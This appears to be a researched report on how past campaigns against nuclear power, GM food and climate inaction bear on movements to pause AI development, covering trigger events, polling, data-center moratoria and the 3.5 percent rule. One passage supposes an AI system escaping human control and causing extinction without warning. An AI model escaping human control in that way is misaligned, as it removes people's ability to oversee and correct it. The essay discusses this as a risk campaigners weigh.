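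### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. Nobody died at the time. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* reports that Americans' support for building more nuclear plants fell from about 60 percent before the accident to about 45 percent immediately afterward, while opposition rose from 30 percent to about 45 percent. Earlier American reactor accidents, some of them fatal, had attracted far less attention. This one came less than two weeks after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company that covers it up. The plant's operator then acted much like the company in the film. One spokesman said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown", which regulators soon contradicted.

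Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident, which is often blamed for the decline of the American nuclear industry.

Chernobyl, in April 1986, was much worse, and its fallout reached most of Europe. Hoffman and Durlak (2016), in *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, counted one reactor closure worldwide in 1986 and 28 over the next four years. They link the increase to Chernobyl. This is only partly convincing, because several of the 1990 closures were East German reactors shut down during reunification. World nuclear electricity output kept rising as utilities finished plants they had already started.

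*Lessons from Three Mile Island* reports that the strength of the public reaction to Chernobyl in different European countries was unrelated to how badly the radiation had affected them. French and German voters held similar views on nuclear power, and the paper attributes the difference in the two countries' policies to the fact that only the German campaigners had a political party behind them.

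The third accident began on March 11, 2011, when a tsunami about 15 meters high hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, which engineers had designed to withstand 5.7 meters. Water flooded the backup generators in the basement, and three reactors melted down. In the United States, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57 percent in 2008 to 43 percent after the accident. American regulators ordered safety checks and concluded that the same sequence of events was unlikely in the United States. The French authorities told operators to protect vital equipment better against "extreme natural hazards", and protests in France drew 1,000 to 5,000 people each. Neither government closed a reactor because of Fukushima, but Germany decided to close all of its reactors.

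### Eighty days in Germany

German campaigners had been campaigning against nuclear power for 36 years before the Fukushima accident. In March 1979, farmers opposed to a nuclear waste site at Gorleben were driving their tractors to Hannover when news of Three Mile Island arrived, and a huge crowd met them there. The movement was one of the main forces behind the founding of the Green Party in 1980. In 2002, a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that gave reactors an average life of 32 years, so the last would close in about 2022, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021).

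Angela Merkel, then in opposition, promised to undo Germany's nuclear phaseout. DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout* quotes her as saying in 2006 that she would "always consider it absurd" to close safe plants that emit no carbon dioxide. In late 2010, as chancellor, she extended the lives of seven reactors by eight years and of the other ten by 14. About 40,000 people protested in Berlin. Campaigners also planned a human chain from the Neckarwestheim plant to Stuttgart for March 12, 2011. The tsunami struck the day before, and about 60,000 people joined the chain.

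Two days later Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The government took the seven oldest reactors offline, and an eighth was already idle. On March 27 her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, and the Greens got their first state premier.

Merkel had meanwhile asked two panels for expert advice, and they looked at different questions. On May 16 the Reactor Safety Commission found that German plants seemed better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures. On May 30 the Ethics Commission (2011), a panel that included academics, politicians and business people, recommended that Germany leave nuclear power anyway. According to the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*, the commission concluded that people's perception of the risk had changed, though the risk itself might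 not have. More than 200,000 people had marched in over 20 cities the weekend before, by HuffPost's count. The government announced its decision to leave nuclear power on May 30 as well, 80 days after the tsunami, and the environment minister called it irreversible (Happe, 2011, *Germany to scrap nuclear power by 2022*). Over 80 percent of the Bundestag's members voted for the phase-out law in June.

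Politicians could move this fast because they were mostly restoring a policy that campaigners had won once and lost only months before Fukushima. BASE's *After Fukushima*, an account by the federal office for nuclear waste safety, says the new law cancelled the 2010 extension and reinstated the reactors' 2002 electricity allowances. The eight idle reactors never restarted.

Scholars still argue about why the accident had this effect in Germany. In *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games*, Schneider (2025) reviews explanations based on elections, the Green Party, news coverage, the renewable energy industry and a long-standing German fear of technological risk. He notes that Germany reacted most strongly even though its risk of earthquakes and tsunamis is low.

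Hoffman and Durlak give three reasons: renewable energy companies were ready to replace nuclear power, the Ethics Commission had a clear moral message, and campaigners used old ties between Germany and Japan to make the disaster feel close. The last reason is the least persuasive. Green leaders argued that if a high-tech country like Japan couldn't control nuclear power, nobody could, but that argument doesn't depend on shared history. Switzerland also decided to phase out nuclear power, without such ties to Japan.

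*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2017) examines 12 democracies and suggests that an accident is more likely to change policy when protest is intense, matches public opinion and has major political allies. It also suggests that intense protest is more likely where campaigners already have organizations and an ongoing dispute that they can connect to the accident. The paper offers these as hypotheses for others to test. Germany fits all of them, but it is one of the countries used to develop them.

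This makes it hard to divide the credit between the accident and the movement. Merkel's extension would probably have survived at least until the next election without Fukushima, but if there had been no movement, Germany might have responded to the accident by ordering better backup generators, as France did. Harrison's estimate that protest added 10 to 30 percentage points to the chance of the exit seems reasonable for the 2011 marches but too low for all the campaigning since 1975.

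### GM food: opposition without an accident

Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 53 percent in Britain, although there had been no known GM disaster comparable to Chernobyl.

The figures come from surveys for the European Commission that Gaskell (2000) describes in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*. Interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Gaskell counted people as opponents only if they gave the answer unfavourable to GM food on all four questions, and calculated the percentages without anyone who skipped a question or gave an unusual mix of answers. Including those people changes the result for the European Union as a whole considerably.

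| GM food in the European Union | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents, as a share of people with a settled view | 39% | 53% |
| Opponents, as a share of everyone asked | 20% | 24% |
| Supporters, as a share of everyone asked | 32% | 21% |

Many more people stopped supporting GM food than became firm opponents of it. That still helped the campaigners, because a supermarket loses little by dropping an ingredient that few customers would defend.

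Two unrelated events are usually given as the triggers. In March 1996 the British government admitted, after years of reassurance, that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" had probably given people a fatal brain disease. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and within days newspapers were writing about human cloning and eugenics. Neither event was evidence about GM soybeans, but mad cow disease gave people a reason to doubt officials who said a food was safe. Gaskell thinks food scares may explain why Europeans disliked GM food more than GM crops.

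The dates make mad cow disease a weaker explanation for the rise, though. The first survey was in the autumn of 1996, about half a year after the British announcement, so its results already reflected the initial shock. The same news also reached countries that reacted very differently. In 1999, among people with a settled view, 81 percent of Greeks were opposed but only 25 percent of the Dutch. Gaskell suggests that the Greek change may have come from an intensive national campaign that led to supermarket boycotts.

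British supermarkets removed GM ingredients mainly to keep up with their competitors, but shoppers in Gaskell's focus groups took the removal as confirmation of their fears. One response was "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us." The campaign had produced the effect of a small trigger event without anyone falling ill.

Opposition also outlasted the scares. By 2005 Europeans were as optimistic about biotechnology in general as they had been in 1991, but 58 percent of those with a settled view still opposed GM food, according to Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006), in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*. (The Union had ten more members by then, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.)

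Genetically modified (GM) food shows that a technology can lose public support without causing a disaster. But a real scandal over other food helped the campaigners against GM, so it is less clear that a technology can lose support when nothing else has gone wrong.

### Has AI already had its trigger event?

In June 2025 Social Change Lab argued in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, that AI had not had a trigger event and that people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". The article adds that such events mostly strengthen movements that already exist. *Lessons from Three Mile Island* says major AI legislation is unlikely without a "warning shot", an accident that does visible damage short of catastrophe.

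Public opinion has already shifted without an AI disaster. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. The rise coincided with ChatGPT's spread and the open letter calling for a pause. The share then stayed about the same, at 50 percent in June 2025. AI campaigners lacked people willing to act on their concern, which Social Change Lab calls a "mobilization gap" in a funding proposal on Manifund.

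The Waging Nonviolence article suggested that a trigger event might be an autonomous weapon going wrong or a data breach that exposed millions of people. Something close to each happened in 2026.

**The Minab school strike.** During the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The American military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, to help choose targets. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. The strike was as sudden and terrible as any focusing event, but the public could not tell whether it was an AI disaster or an ordinary wartime one. Even if AI was to blame, the obvious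 remedy would be rules for weapons rather than a halt to AI training.

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, but said the attacks were of familiar kinds and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen. Thousands of separate break-ins give campaigners no single date, place or photograph to point to, and victims are more likely to demand better security than a freeze on AI.

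Jacob Coxon's resignation posts in September warned of a harm that had not happened. They reached a huge audience, but the October walkout that followed drew only small crowds.

None of the three events has done for AI activism what Fukushima did for the German anti-nuclear campaign. Crowd sizes don't show whether the events changed public opinion, and Pew's 2025 figure is at best a baseline. To measure the effect, a pollster would have to ask the same question shortly before and after each event. Even then, the effects of the cyberattacks and the warnings would be hard to separate because they overlapped.

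### Injustice or risk?

Perhaps campaigners are waiting for the wrong kind of event. The sociologist William Gamson argued that a sense of injustice moves people to act, and that abstract arguments about future effects don't, even when people accept them. A 10 percent chance of extinction lacks the victim and culprit that an injustice has.

Harrison found some support for this in the campaign against SCoPEx, the Harvard sun-dimming project. Newspapers turned a distant risk into a story about Indigenous Sámi people standing up to a rich American university with money from Bill Gates.

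San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, eight months before the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system had misidentified. The Waging Nonviolence article therefore has the order wrong for San Francisco when it claims that activists used the arrest to force that city and others to ban the technology.

The strongest complaints have combined risk and injustice. The British shoppers were afraid of the food and angry that nobody had told them about it. At Three Mile Island, people feared the radiation more because officials had to take back their reassurances. Coxon also combines the two by accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives," which identifies who is imposing the risk on whom. But a campaign that treats AI companies as villains may lose the employees who agree with it.

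Social Change Lab's proposal includes an experiment on this, in which about 1,600 people in Britain and the United States would read about different AI harms, such as job losses, surveillance or extinction. The researchers would measure which messages made people more likely to sign a petition or join a group. That would be better evidence than Harrison's case or San Francisco's, though signing a petition doesn't show that someone would join a march.

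### Preparing for an event nobody can schedule

The German and *Exxon Valdez* cases support the usual advice to organize before an accident and have a demand ready. The human chain to Stuttgart took months to plan. The 2002 law had already settled which reactors would close and roughly when. To be similarly prepared, an AI campaign needs local groups, support from some legislators and a finished bill.

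The quality of a bill matters because a government frightened by a disaster may pass whatever bill is available. After Fukushima, German officials ordered the first reactors offline two months before the safety experts reported, and in 2013 a court ruled that the order to shut one plant had been unlawful. The American government reorganized its nuclear regulator after Three Mile Island, but *Lessons from Three Mile Island* argues that this did little for safety and that the industry's own reforms did more. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill in the week after an AI disaster, it might not have time to sort out the sponsors' two definitions of superintelligence.

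Activists' opponents can prepare for a disaster too. American and French officials described Fukushima as a freak natural event, which made it a lesson about flood protection rather than nuclear power. After an AI-assisted attack, companies could just as easily argue that the country needs stronger AI to defend itself.

Campaigners who fear extinction have a more basic reason not to wait for an accident. Nearly everyone survived each reactor accident and could campaign afterwards, but an AI system capable of escaping human control might cause extinction without any smaller warning first. If there were a warning, it might come only a few weeks ahead, which may be too little time for governments to act. After Fukushima, Germany took 80 days to return to a nuclear phase-out it had already written into law.

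## Opposing a technology that people use and like

When Germany took eight reactors offline in 2011, few households noticed. AI campaigners have a harder job, because about half of American adults now use chatbots and many would miss them. In earlier disputes, people tolerated far more risk from technologies that benefited them than from those that didn't.

### Insulin, tomato paste and diesel

The GM soybeans that reached Europe in 1996 helped farmers control weeds, but shoppers got at most a slightly lower price, so they lost almost nothing by refusing the soybeans. Diabetics, however, needed insulin every day, and Eli Lilly had sold insulin made by genetically modified bacteria since 1982. In the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, most people with an opinion supported using genetic modification to make medicines, including many who thought it risky. Gaskell and colleagues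 concluded in 1997 that Europeans would accept some risk from biotechnology if they found it useful and had no moral objection.

One GM food did offer shoppers a benefit. From February 1996 two British supermarket chains sold a clearly labeled paste made from GM tomatoes for a few pence less per can than ordinary tomato paste. It sold well until late 1998, when sales collapsed after Pusztai's television appearance despite the lower price. The supermarkets dropped it the next year.

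Fossil fuels are the opposite case, because people who worry about the climate still have to drive to work. In 2018 the French government, partly to cut emissions, planned to raise fuel taxes the following January, with diesel going up by 6.5 cents a liter. Diesel had already become much more expensive that year, and the government had just abolished most of the tax on wealth. On November 17 nearly 300,000 people in yellow safety vests protested across the country, many of them from small towns with few buses. The government dropped the increase within three weeks.

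The economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre later surveyed about 3,000 French people on a fuel tax that would return all the money in equal payments to every adult. Most households would have gained money, but about 70 percent of respondents rejected the tax, and most overestimated what they would lose. So a campaign can meet opposition over a cost that people mistakenly believe they will bear.

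### Using AI and worrying about it

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February. Forty-nine percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, when the question was slightly different, and 24 percent used them every day. Sixty-three percent said AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2 percent said too slowly.

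By June, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The more concerned group was also 52 percent in August 2023, so Americans have not become less worried overall as chatbots have spread.

Adults under 30 stand out for how much they use AI, and they are also the most pessimistic about it. Among them, 48 percent expect it to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over. But the young people who use chatbots may not be the ones who worry, so it is hard to tell from these figures how use and worry are related in individuals.

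Since 49 percent of adults use chatbots and 63 percent think AI is advancing too quickly, at least 12 percent must be in both groups. That is about a quarter of chatbot users, and the real share is probably much higher. At most one user in 25 thinks AI is advancing too slowly.

A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 66 percent used AI regularly and 46 percent were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth of respondents used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

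Many people seem to like the AI tools they have but dislike where the technology is going. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30 percent of adults thought chatbots made them more productive, while only 5 percent thought chatbots made them less productive. They also found that more people expected AI to harm them personally over the next 20 years than expected it to benefit them.

No large survey seems to have asked what people would give up for a halt to AI training. The closest figure comes from the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who reported in 2025 that American users of generative AI wanted $98 on average to go without it for a month. That is for losing today's tools, which a halt to training would not necessarily take away. But it is a reason to be wary of polls that ask whether people support a pause without mentioning what they might have to give up.

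### Would users really keep their chatbots?

Campaigners reply that a halt to training new models would leave existing chatbots in place. This is true of a freeze, though perhaps not of the Sanders–Casar ban. The reply also depends on users accepting chatbots that stopped improving, and on companies continuing to run them.

Ordinary users might accept a pause on new AI models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Programmers and other professionals would probably mind a pause more, especially if competitors abroad had better models.

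The people with the most to lose from opposition to AI may not use chatbots. A patient waiting for a drug that a better model might help find is in much the same position as the diabetics who needed GM insulin. AI companies can appeal to such patients' needs more easily than Monsanto could when it defended GM soybeans.

Companies don't normally keep old models for long. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. But during a halt, a company's existing models would be its best ones, and it would no longer be spending money on training their successors, so it would have good reason to keep selling them. It might still raise prices or end the free versions if investors who had been paying for growth lost interest.

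Maintenance is a bigger problem. Engineers retrain models to fix security flaws and add recent information. A halt that forbade this would make the chatbots slowly get worse, but allowing it would let companies describe improvements as maintenance. An agreement would need to specify how much retraining was allowed, which makes the promise to users harder to state in a slogan.

### Choosing a target people don't love

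Campaigners often avoid this problem by targeting a part of the industry that the public doesn't like. Opponents of GM food attacked Monsanto and mostly ignored insulin made with GM microbes. Climate campaigners targeted coal plants, pipelines and oil company shares. Some blocked roads instead, which angered many drivers.

For AI activists, the obvious target is the data center. *The data center fight is going global* (Rogers, 2026) describes a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed having an AI data center in their area, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant. If Gallup's sample is comparable with Pew's, at least two in five chatbot users would oppose a data center near their homes. They could do this without giving up the chatbot, because it works just as well from a data center in another state.

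### The fight over data centers

In early 2025 Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company, counted 142 activist groups in 24 states. Fortune reported that the number of active groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March 2026. Better counting may explain some of that increase, but the number of groups is clearly rising.

Opponents of data centers come from both parties. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) reported that 69 percent of Wisconsin voters thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, including 62 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) adds that Black environmental organizers had been fighting these projects for years. People complain about electricity bills, water, noise,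 farmland and tax breaks. One resident told local media that the cost of improving the grid "doesn't go to the developer" but to the utility's customers.

Local governments acted first. By the end of June 2026 they had passed more than 300 data center bans and moratoria, most of them that year, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). In October, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News, 2026) put the total close to 500. Seattle became the largest city to adopt a moratorium, after residents sent its council more than 96,000 emails.

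States were slower. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium to take effect. It pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the pause lasts until officials finish an environmental study. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

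Aton reported in August that other governors hesitated to follow (*Coming to a county near you*, 2026). That may change, because the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for pauses (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

Ohio had 21 of the 41 local data center measures on the November ballot (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, backed changes to ten town and city charters, and all ten passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote. The only result that favored developers came from Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

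Forty wins out of 41 is a little less impressive than it looks, because some measures were only advisory and the question mostly reached the ballot where opponents were already organized. But opposition extends beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

The measures vary a great deal in what they stop.

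| Place | Measure | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Voters must approve tax incentives | Projects already under construction |
| New York State | No new state environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | Smaller sites; some medical, educational and manufacturing uses |
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Ban above 25 megawatts | Smaller sites |
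| Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | Ban on data centers | Sites in neighboring towns |

### How many projects did they stop?

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

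Delaying a project achieves much less than cancelling it, but headlines often count the two together. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) did this for the second quarter. An earlier Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, separated them. Over two years, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. If the proportions were the same in the first half of 2026, opponents blocked about $56 billion of projects and delayed the other $142 billion.

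Some blocked projects will also reappear elsewhere. Tilton (2026) found that most bans were in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities were going to rural ones (*Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). Total investment kept rising. President Trump said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor". Some poorer counties may well decide they need the tax revenue.

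### Water and power, or AI?

Data center opponents have won far more votes than anyone campaigning for an AI freeze, but many of them do not object to AI itself. The Dutch town of Zeewolde fought a 200-megawatt data center that Meta proposed in 2021, and Meta dropped the plan in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

Social Change Lab has since run a larger version of the experiment it had proposed on which AI harms move people to act, testing 11 arguments on 3,467 people. Environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, job losses ranked much lower, and extinction came last. People who felt angry were more willing to act than people who felt afraid. Saying in a survey that they would act is weaker evidence than people actually voting or marching, but the result fits what happened in Ohio.

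The most effective argument is about water and electricity, which is awkward for a campaigner worried about extinction because a company can answer it without changing its models. The company can pay for its own power supply, recycle its cooling water and install quieter fans. New York's plans include making developers contribute to grid upgrades, and Chang reports that communities used their pauses partly to negotiate benefits. Once a town gets what it asked for, it may drop its objections.

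Local complaints can also grow into broader opposition to a technology. At Wyhl, many of the winegrowers who joined the 1975 occupation feared that steam from the cooling towers would block the sun and spoil their grapes. Engineers might have fixed that with a different cooling system, but the growers met students and scientists who opposed nuclear power altogether, and the protest became a model for campaigns across West Germany. AI campaigners who help a town fight a data center could hope for the same, provided they are open about their own reasons for helping.

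MultiState thinks ballot measures could substantially reduce the computing capacity available for AI. Even then, companies would decide how to use the capacity they had. A company short of chips could prioritize training its next model and leave customers with higher prices and tighter usage limits. The campaign would then have made chatbots worse for the people who like them, while training continued.

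## Deciding on numbers or disruption: the 3.5 percent rule, Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil

Data center opponents could put their question on a local ballot, but there is no such vote on whether a company may train its next model. Campaigners who want a freeze need another way to apply pressure. They can try to recruit so many people that a government gives in, or disrupt daily life with the few they have. British climate campaigners tried both, and some of them now protest against AI.

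On December 5, 2026, hundreds of people followed giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg through central London, in a march that Extinction Rebellion organized with Pull the Plug. Two weeks earlier, PauseAI had drawn about 1,000 people to a rally for a moratorium, according to Jordan Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. That was a large increase for PauseAI, whose fundraising post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* had described a protest of 300 people in London as the largest AI safety protest to date.

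### Where the 3.5 percent came from

The *3.5 percent rule* is the observation that campaigns to topple governments rarely failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at their peak. It comes from a list of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, which two American political scientists compiled to compare violent and nonviolent resistance.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) defined a campaign as sustained, visible action toward a political goal, with recognizable leaders and lasting anywhere from days to years. Nearly all the campaigns they included aimed to overthrow a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. The American civil rights movement is not included because it had none of these aims. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that standard,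 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

The article doesn't mention 3.5 percent. Erica Chenoweth noticed the pattern later, while preparing a workshop for activists, and described it in a 2013 TEDx talk. Every campaign on the list that had passed 3.5 percent had won. The Commons Library, an online archive for campaigners, explains that the figure refers to people at one event, usually a mass demonstration, and not to everyone who ever took part. The figure became so popular among American activists that an organizer called it "kind of a golden rule" in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

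The record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because fewer than two dozen campaigns reached 3.5 percent participation. Suppose 15 campaigns passed that threshold and all of them won. The true failure rate could still be 18 percent, since at that rate there would be about a one in 20 chance of 15 straight wins. The success rate above the threshold should also be compared with the rate for all the nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent of which succeeded, most of them with far fewer people.

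It is also hard to tell cause from effect. Huge crowds can bring down a dictator, but people who would never risk prison under a secure dictator may join the protests once they see the army hesitate. In that case the crowd is partly a sign that the government is already falling.

Chenoweth has been more careful about this than most people who quote the rule. Chenoweth (2020), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the figure a description of past movements that guarantees nothing, and thinks organization, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as size. The paper also reports an exception. In Bahrain more than 6 percent of the population took part in the uprising that began in 2011, and it failed. (Saudi Arabia sent troops to help the monarchy.)

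None of the campaigns on the original list was trying to reach 3.5 percent, because nobody had heard of the rule. Chenoweth warns that it may stop working once people aim for it, especially if they skip the years of organizing that earlier movements needed. PBS (2023) says that social media has made it much easier to gather a crowd than it was 50 years ago. A government could take a march that required months of work as a sign that the organizers could do a lot more, but it may not draw the same conclusion from one arranged with a week of posting.

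Hong Kong's protesters had both a narrow demand and broad ones. By the organizers' count, two million people out of a population of about seven and a half million marched on one day in June 2019. The New European's *The 3.5% rule needs protesting* treats Hong Kong as a spectacular failure of the rule. The protesters did get the government to withdraw the extradition bill that had started the protests, but they did not get democratic elections, and Beijing imposed a harsh security law the next year. Demanding an AI moratorium is more like demanding the bill's withdrawal than demanding a change of regime, so Hong Kong is a little more encouraging for AI campaigners than it first looks.

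Mass protest may also be less effective than it used to be. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) argues that civil resistance became less effective during the 2010s because governments got better at dealing with it and movements changed. *Only a moment in time* (2026), a study of transitions to democracy, found that the effect of mass mobilization has varied over time, so an average from the whole twentieth century may not hold for the 2020s.

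### Twelve million Americans

The United States has about 342 million people, so 3.5 percent is about 12 million. Britain has about 69 million, so 3.5 percent is about 2.4 million. A rally of 1,000 people would have to become 2,400 times as large to reach the British figure and 12,000 times as large to reach the American one.

Some very large events in democracies have come close to the threshold or passed it.

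| Event | People | Share of population | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Day, United States, 1970 | 20 million | 10% | Environmental Protection Agency and Clean Air Act within the year |
| Central Park disarmament rally, 1982 | 1 million | 0.4% | No freeze |
| Iraq War march, London, 2003 | 0.75–2 million | 1.3–3.4% | Britain invaded Iraq a month later |
| School climate strike, New Zealand, 2019 | 170,000 | 3.5% | Climate law six weeks later, already before Parliament |
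| "No Kings" protests, United States, October 2025 | Nearly 7 million | 2% | President Trump stayed in office |

The table doesn't support any particular threshold. Earth Day did best, but most of its 20 million people went to talks and school events rather than protests, and politicians in both parties already wanted credit for cleaner air. New Zealand's strike hit the threshold almost exactly, and Greenpeace there announced that this was "enough to change our world". But the government had introduced its climate bill four months earlier, and nearly every member of Parliament voted for it. The strike may have made the vote easier, but there is little sign that it changed anyone's mind.

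AI campaigners have mostly not adopted the rule. Irreplaceable's plan for 2026 is to bring "millions of people into the fight", but it sets no threshold. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* holds that most people already want AI to slow down, and blames the lack of a pause partly on the race between companies and between countries. If that is right, a huge march in one country would show politicians what polls already show, and the race would continue. But groups with roots in Extinction Rebellion may well adopt the rule, because it was central to how Extinction Rebellion began.

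### Extinction Rebellion's use of the rule

Most climate groups in 2018 lobbied, published reports and held marches. Extinction Rebellion's founders thought this had failed and looked for research on what would work. Their plan combined numbers with disruption. Thousands of people would block the center of the capital and let the police arrest them, until the government found it easier to give in than to keep order.

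The group said on its American website that research "shows conclusively" that governments concede or collapse once 3.5 percent of people resist for long enough. Its New York branch summarized this in a video as "3.5% Participation = Always Successful". Roger Hallam, one of the founders, said that anyone who denied it would happen was "completely social scientifically illiterate". In the same statement, he said that it was happening in a Western democracy for the first time.

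In *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (2020), Kyle Matthews, a member of Extinction Rebellion in New Zealand, collected these statements and went back to the data behind them. The original list contains no nonviolent campaigns from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand. He thinks democracies respond to protest differently from dictatorships. A dictator's main option is repression, which can make soldiers and officials change sides. An elected government can grant a small part of the demand, offer the movement's leaders a seat on a committee, or pass a law about where people may protest.

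Matthews is right about the data, but the lack of evidence means only that nobody knew whether the plan would succeed or fail in Britain. Chenoweth had said much the same in a radio interview in 2016. Matthews also quotes a better objection from Rupert Read, one of the group's spokespeople. Read pointed out that the movements that passed 3.5 percent had been trying to speak to the whole country and reached those numbers as a result. A group that aims for the number might be tempted to focus on the few percent who already agree with it.

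### From Oxford Circus to Canning Town

In April 2019 the plan seemed to be working. Protesters parked a pink boat in the middle of Oxford Circus, and Parliament declared a climate emergency within weeks. By June, a then-record 27 percent of Britons named the environment as one of the country's three biggest problems in YouGov's regular poll.

The net-zero law that followed is weaker evidence of the protests' influence than it looks. The government had asked its climate advisers in October 2018 whether to adopt a tougher target, before Extinction Rebellion had blocked any roads. On May 2, 2019, the advisers recommended net zero by 2050, and the government accepted in June. School strikers were marching in the same months. Given this timing, the influence of protest was probably at the lower end of Harrison's range, around 40 percentage points, and some of the credit belongs to the students.

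The second wave of protests, in October, went badly. On the morning of October 17, two men climbed onto the roof of an Underground train at Canning Town, in a poor part of east London, and stopped it from leaving. Commuters threw food at them, dragged one of them down and kicked him. A large majority of members voting in an internal poll had opposed any action on the Underground, but Extinction Rebellion could not stop the protest because any small group that accepted its principles could act under its name. The train was electric and full of people who had not driven to work, so even sympathetic viewers struggled to say what the protest was for.

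On the last day of 2022, Extinction Rebellion published a statement headed "We Quit", which said it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic for a while and put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". The result was The Big One, a four-day gathering outside Parliament in April 2023, supported by about 200 other organizations. The organizers wanted 100,000 people, about 0.15 percent of the population, and claimed that tens of thousands came. Families attended, the police had little to do, and newspapers covered it far less than they had covered the boat. The government ignored the group's deadline for a reply.

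The same organizers tried disruption and then numbers, in the same city and for the same cause, four years apart. That is about as close as a real movement gets to testing one against the other. The peaceful crowd of tens of thousands got less coverage than the few thousand people who sat in the road. The comparison isn't clean, because climate change was newer as front-page news in 2019 and the government was different.

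### Just Stop Oil

By then Just Stop Oil had taken up the disruption. Many of its members came from Extinction Rebellion or from Insulate Britain, a group that had blocked motorways in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. Just Stop Oil began in the spring of 2022 by blocking oil terminals, which were at least related to its demand. That summer and autumn it moved on to roads, sports events and art galleries.

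Phoebe Plummer and Anna Holland threw tomato soup at *Sunflowers* on October 14, 2022. The glass protected the painting, but the soup damaged its frame, and video of the protest spread worldwide. Three weeks later, 45 people climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, on four successive days. Prosecutors later said they had delayed more than 700,000 vehicles, or about 15,500 for each protester, and had cost the police £1.1 million.

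That ratio explains the appeal of disruption to any small group. It is also why the government reacted as strongly as it did.

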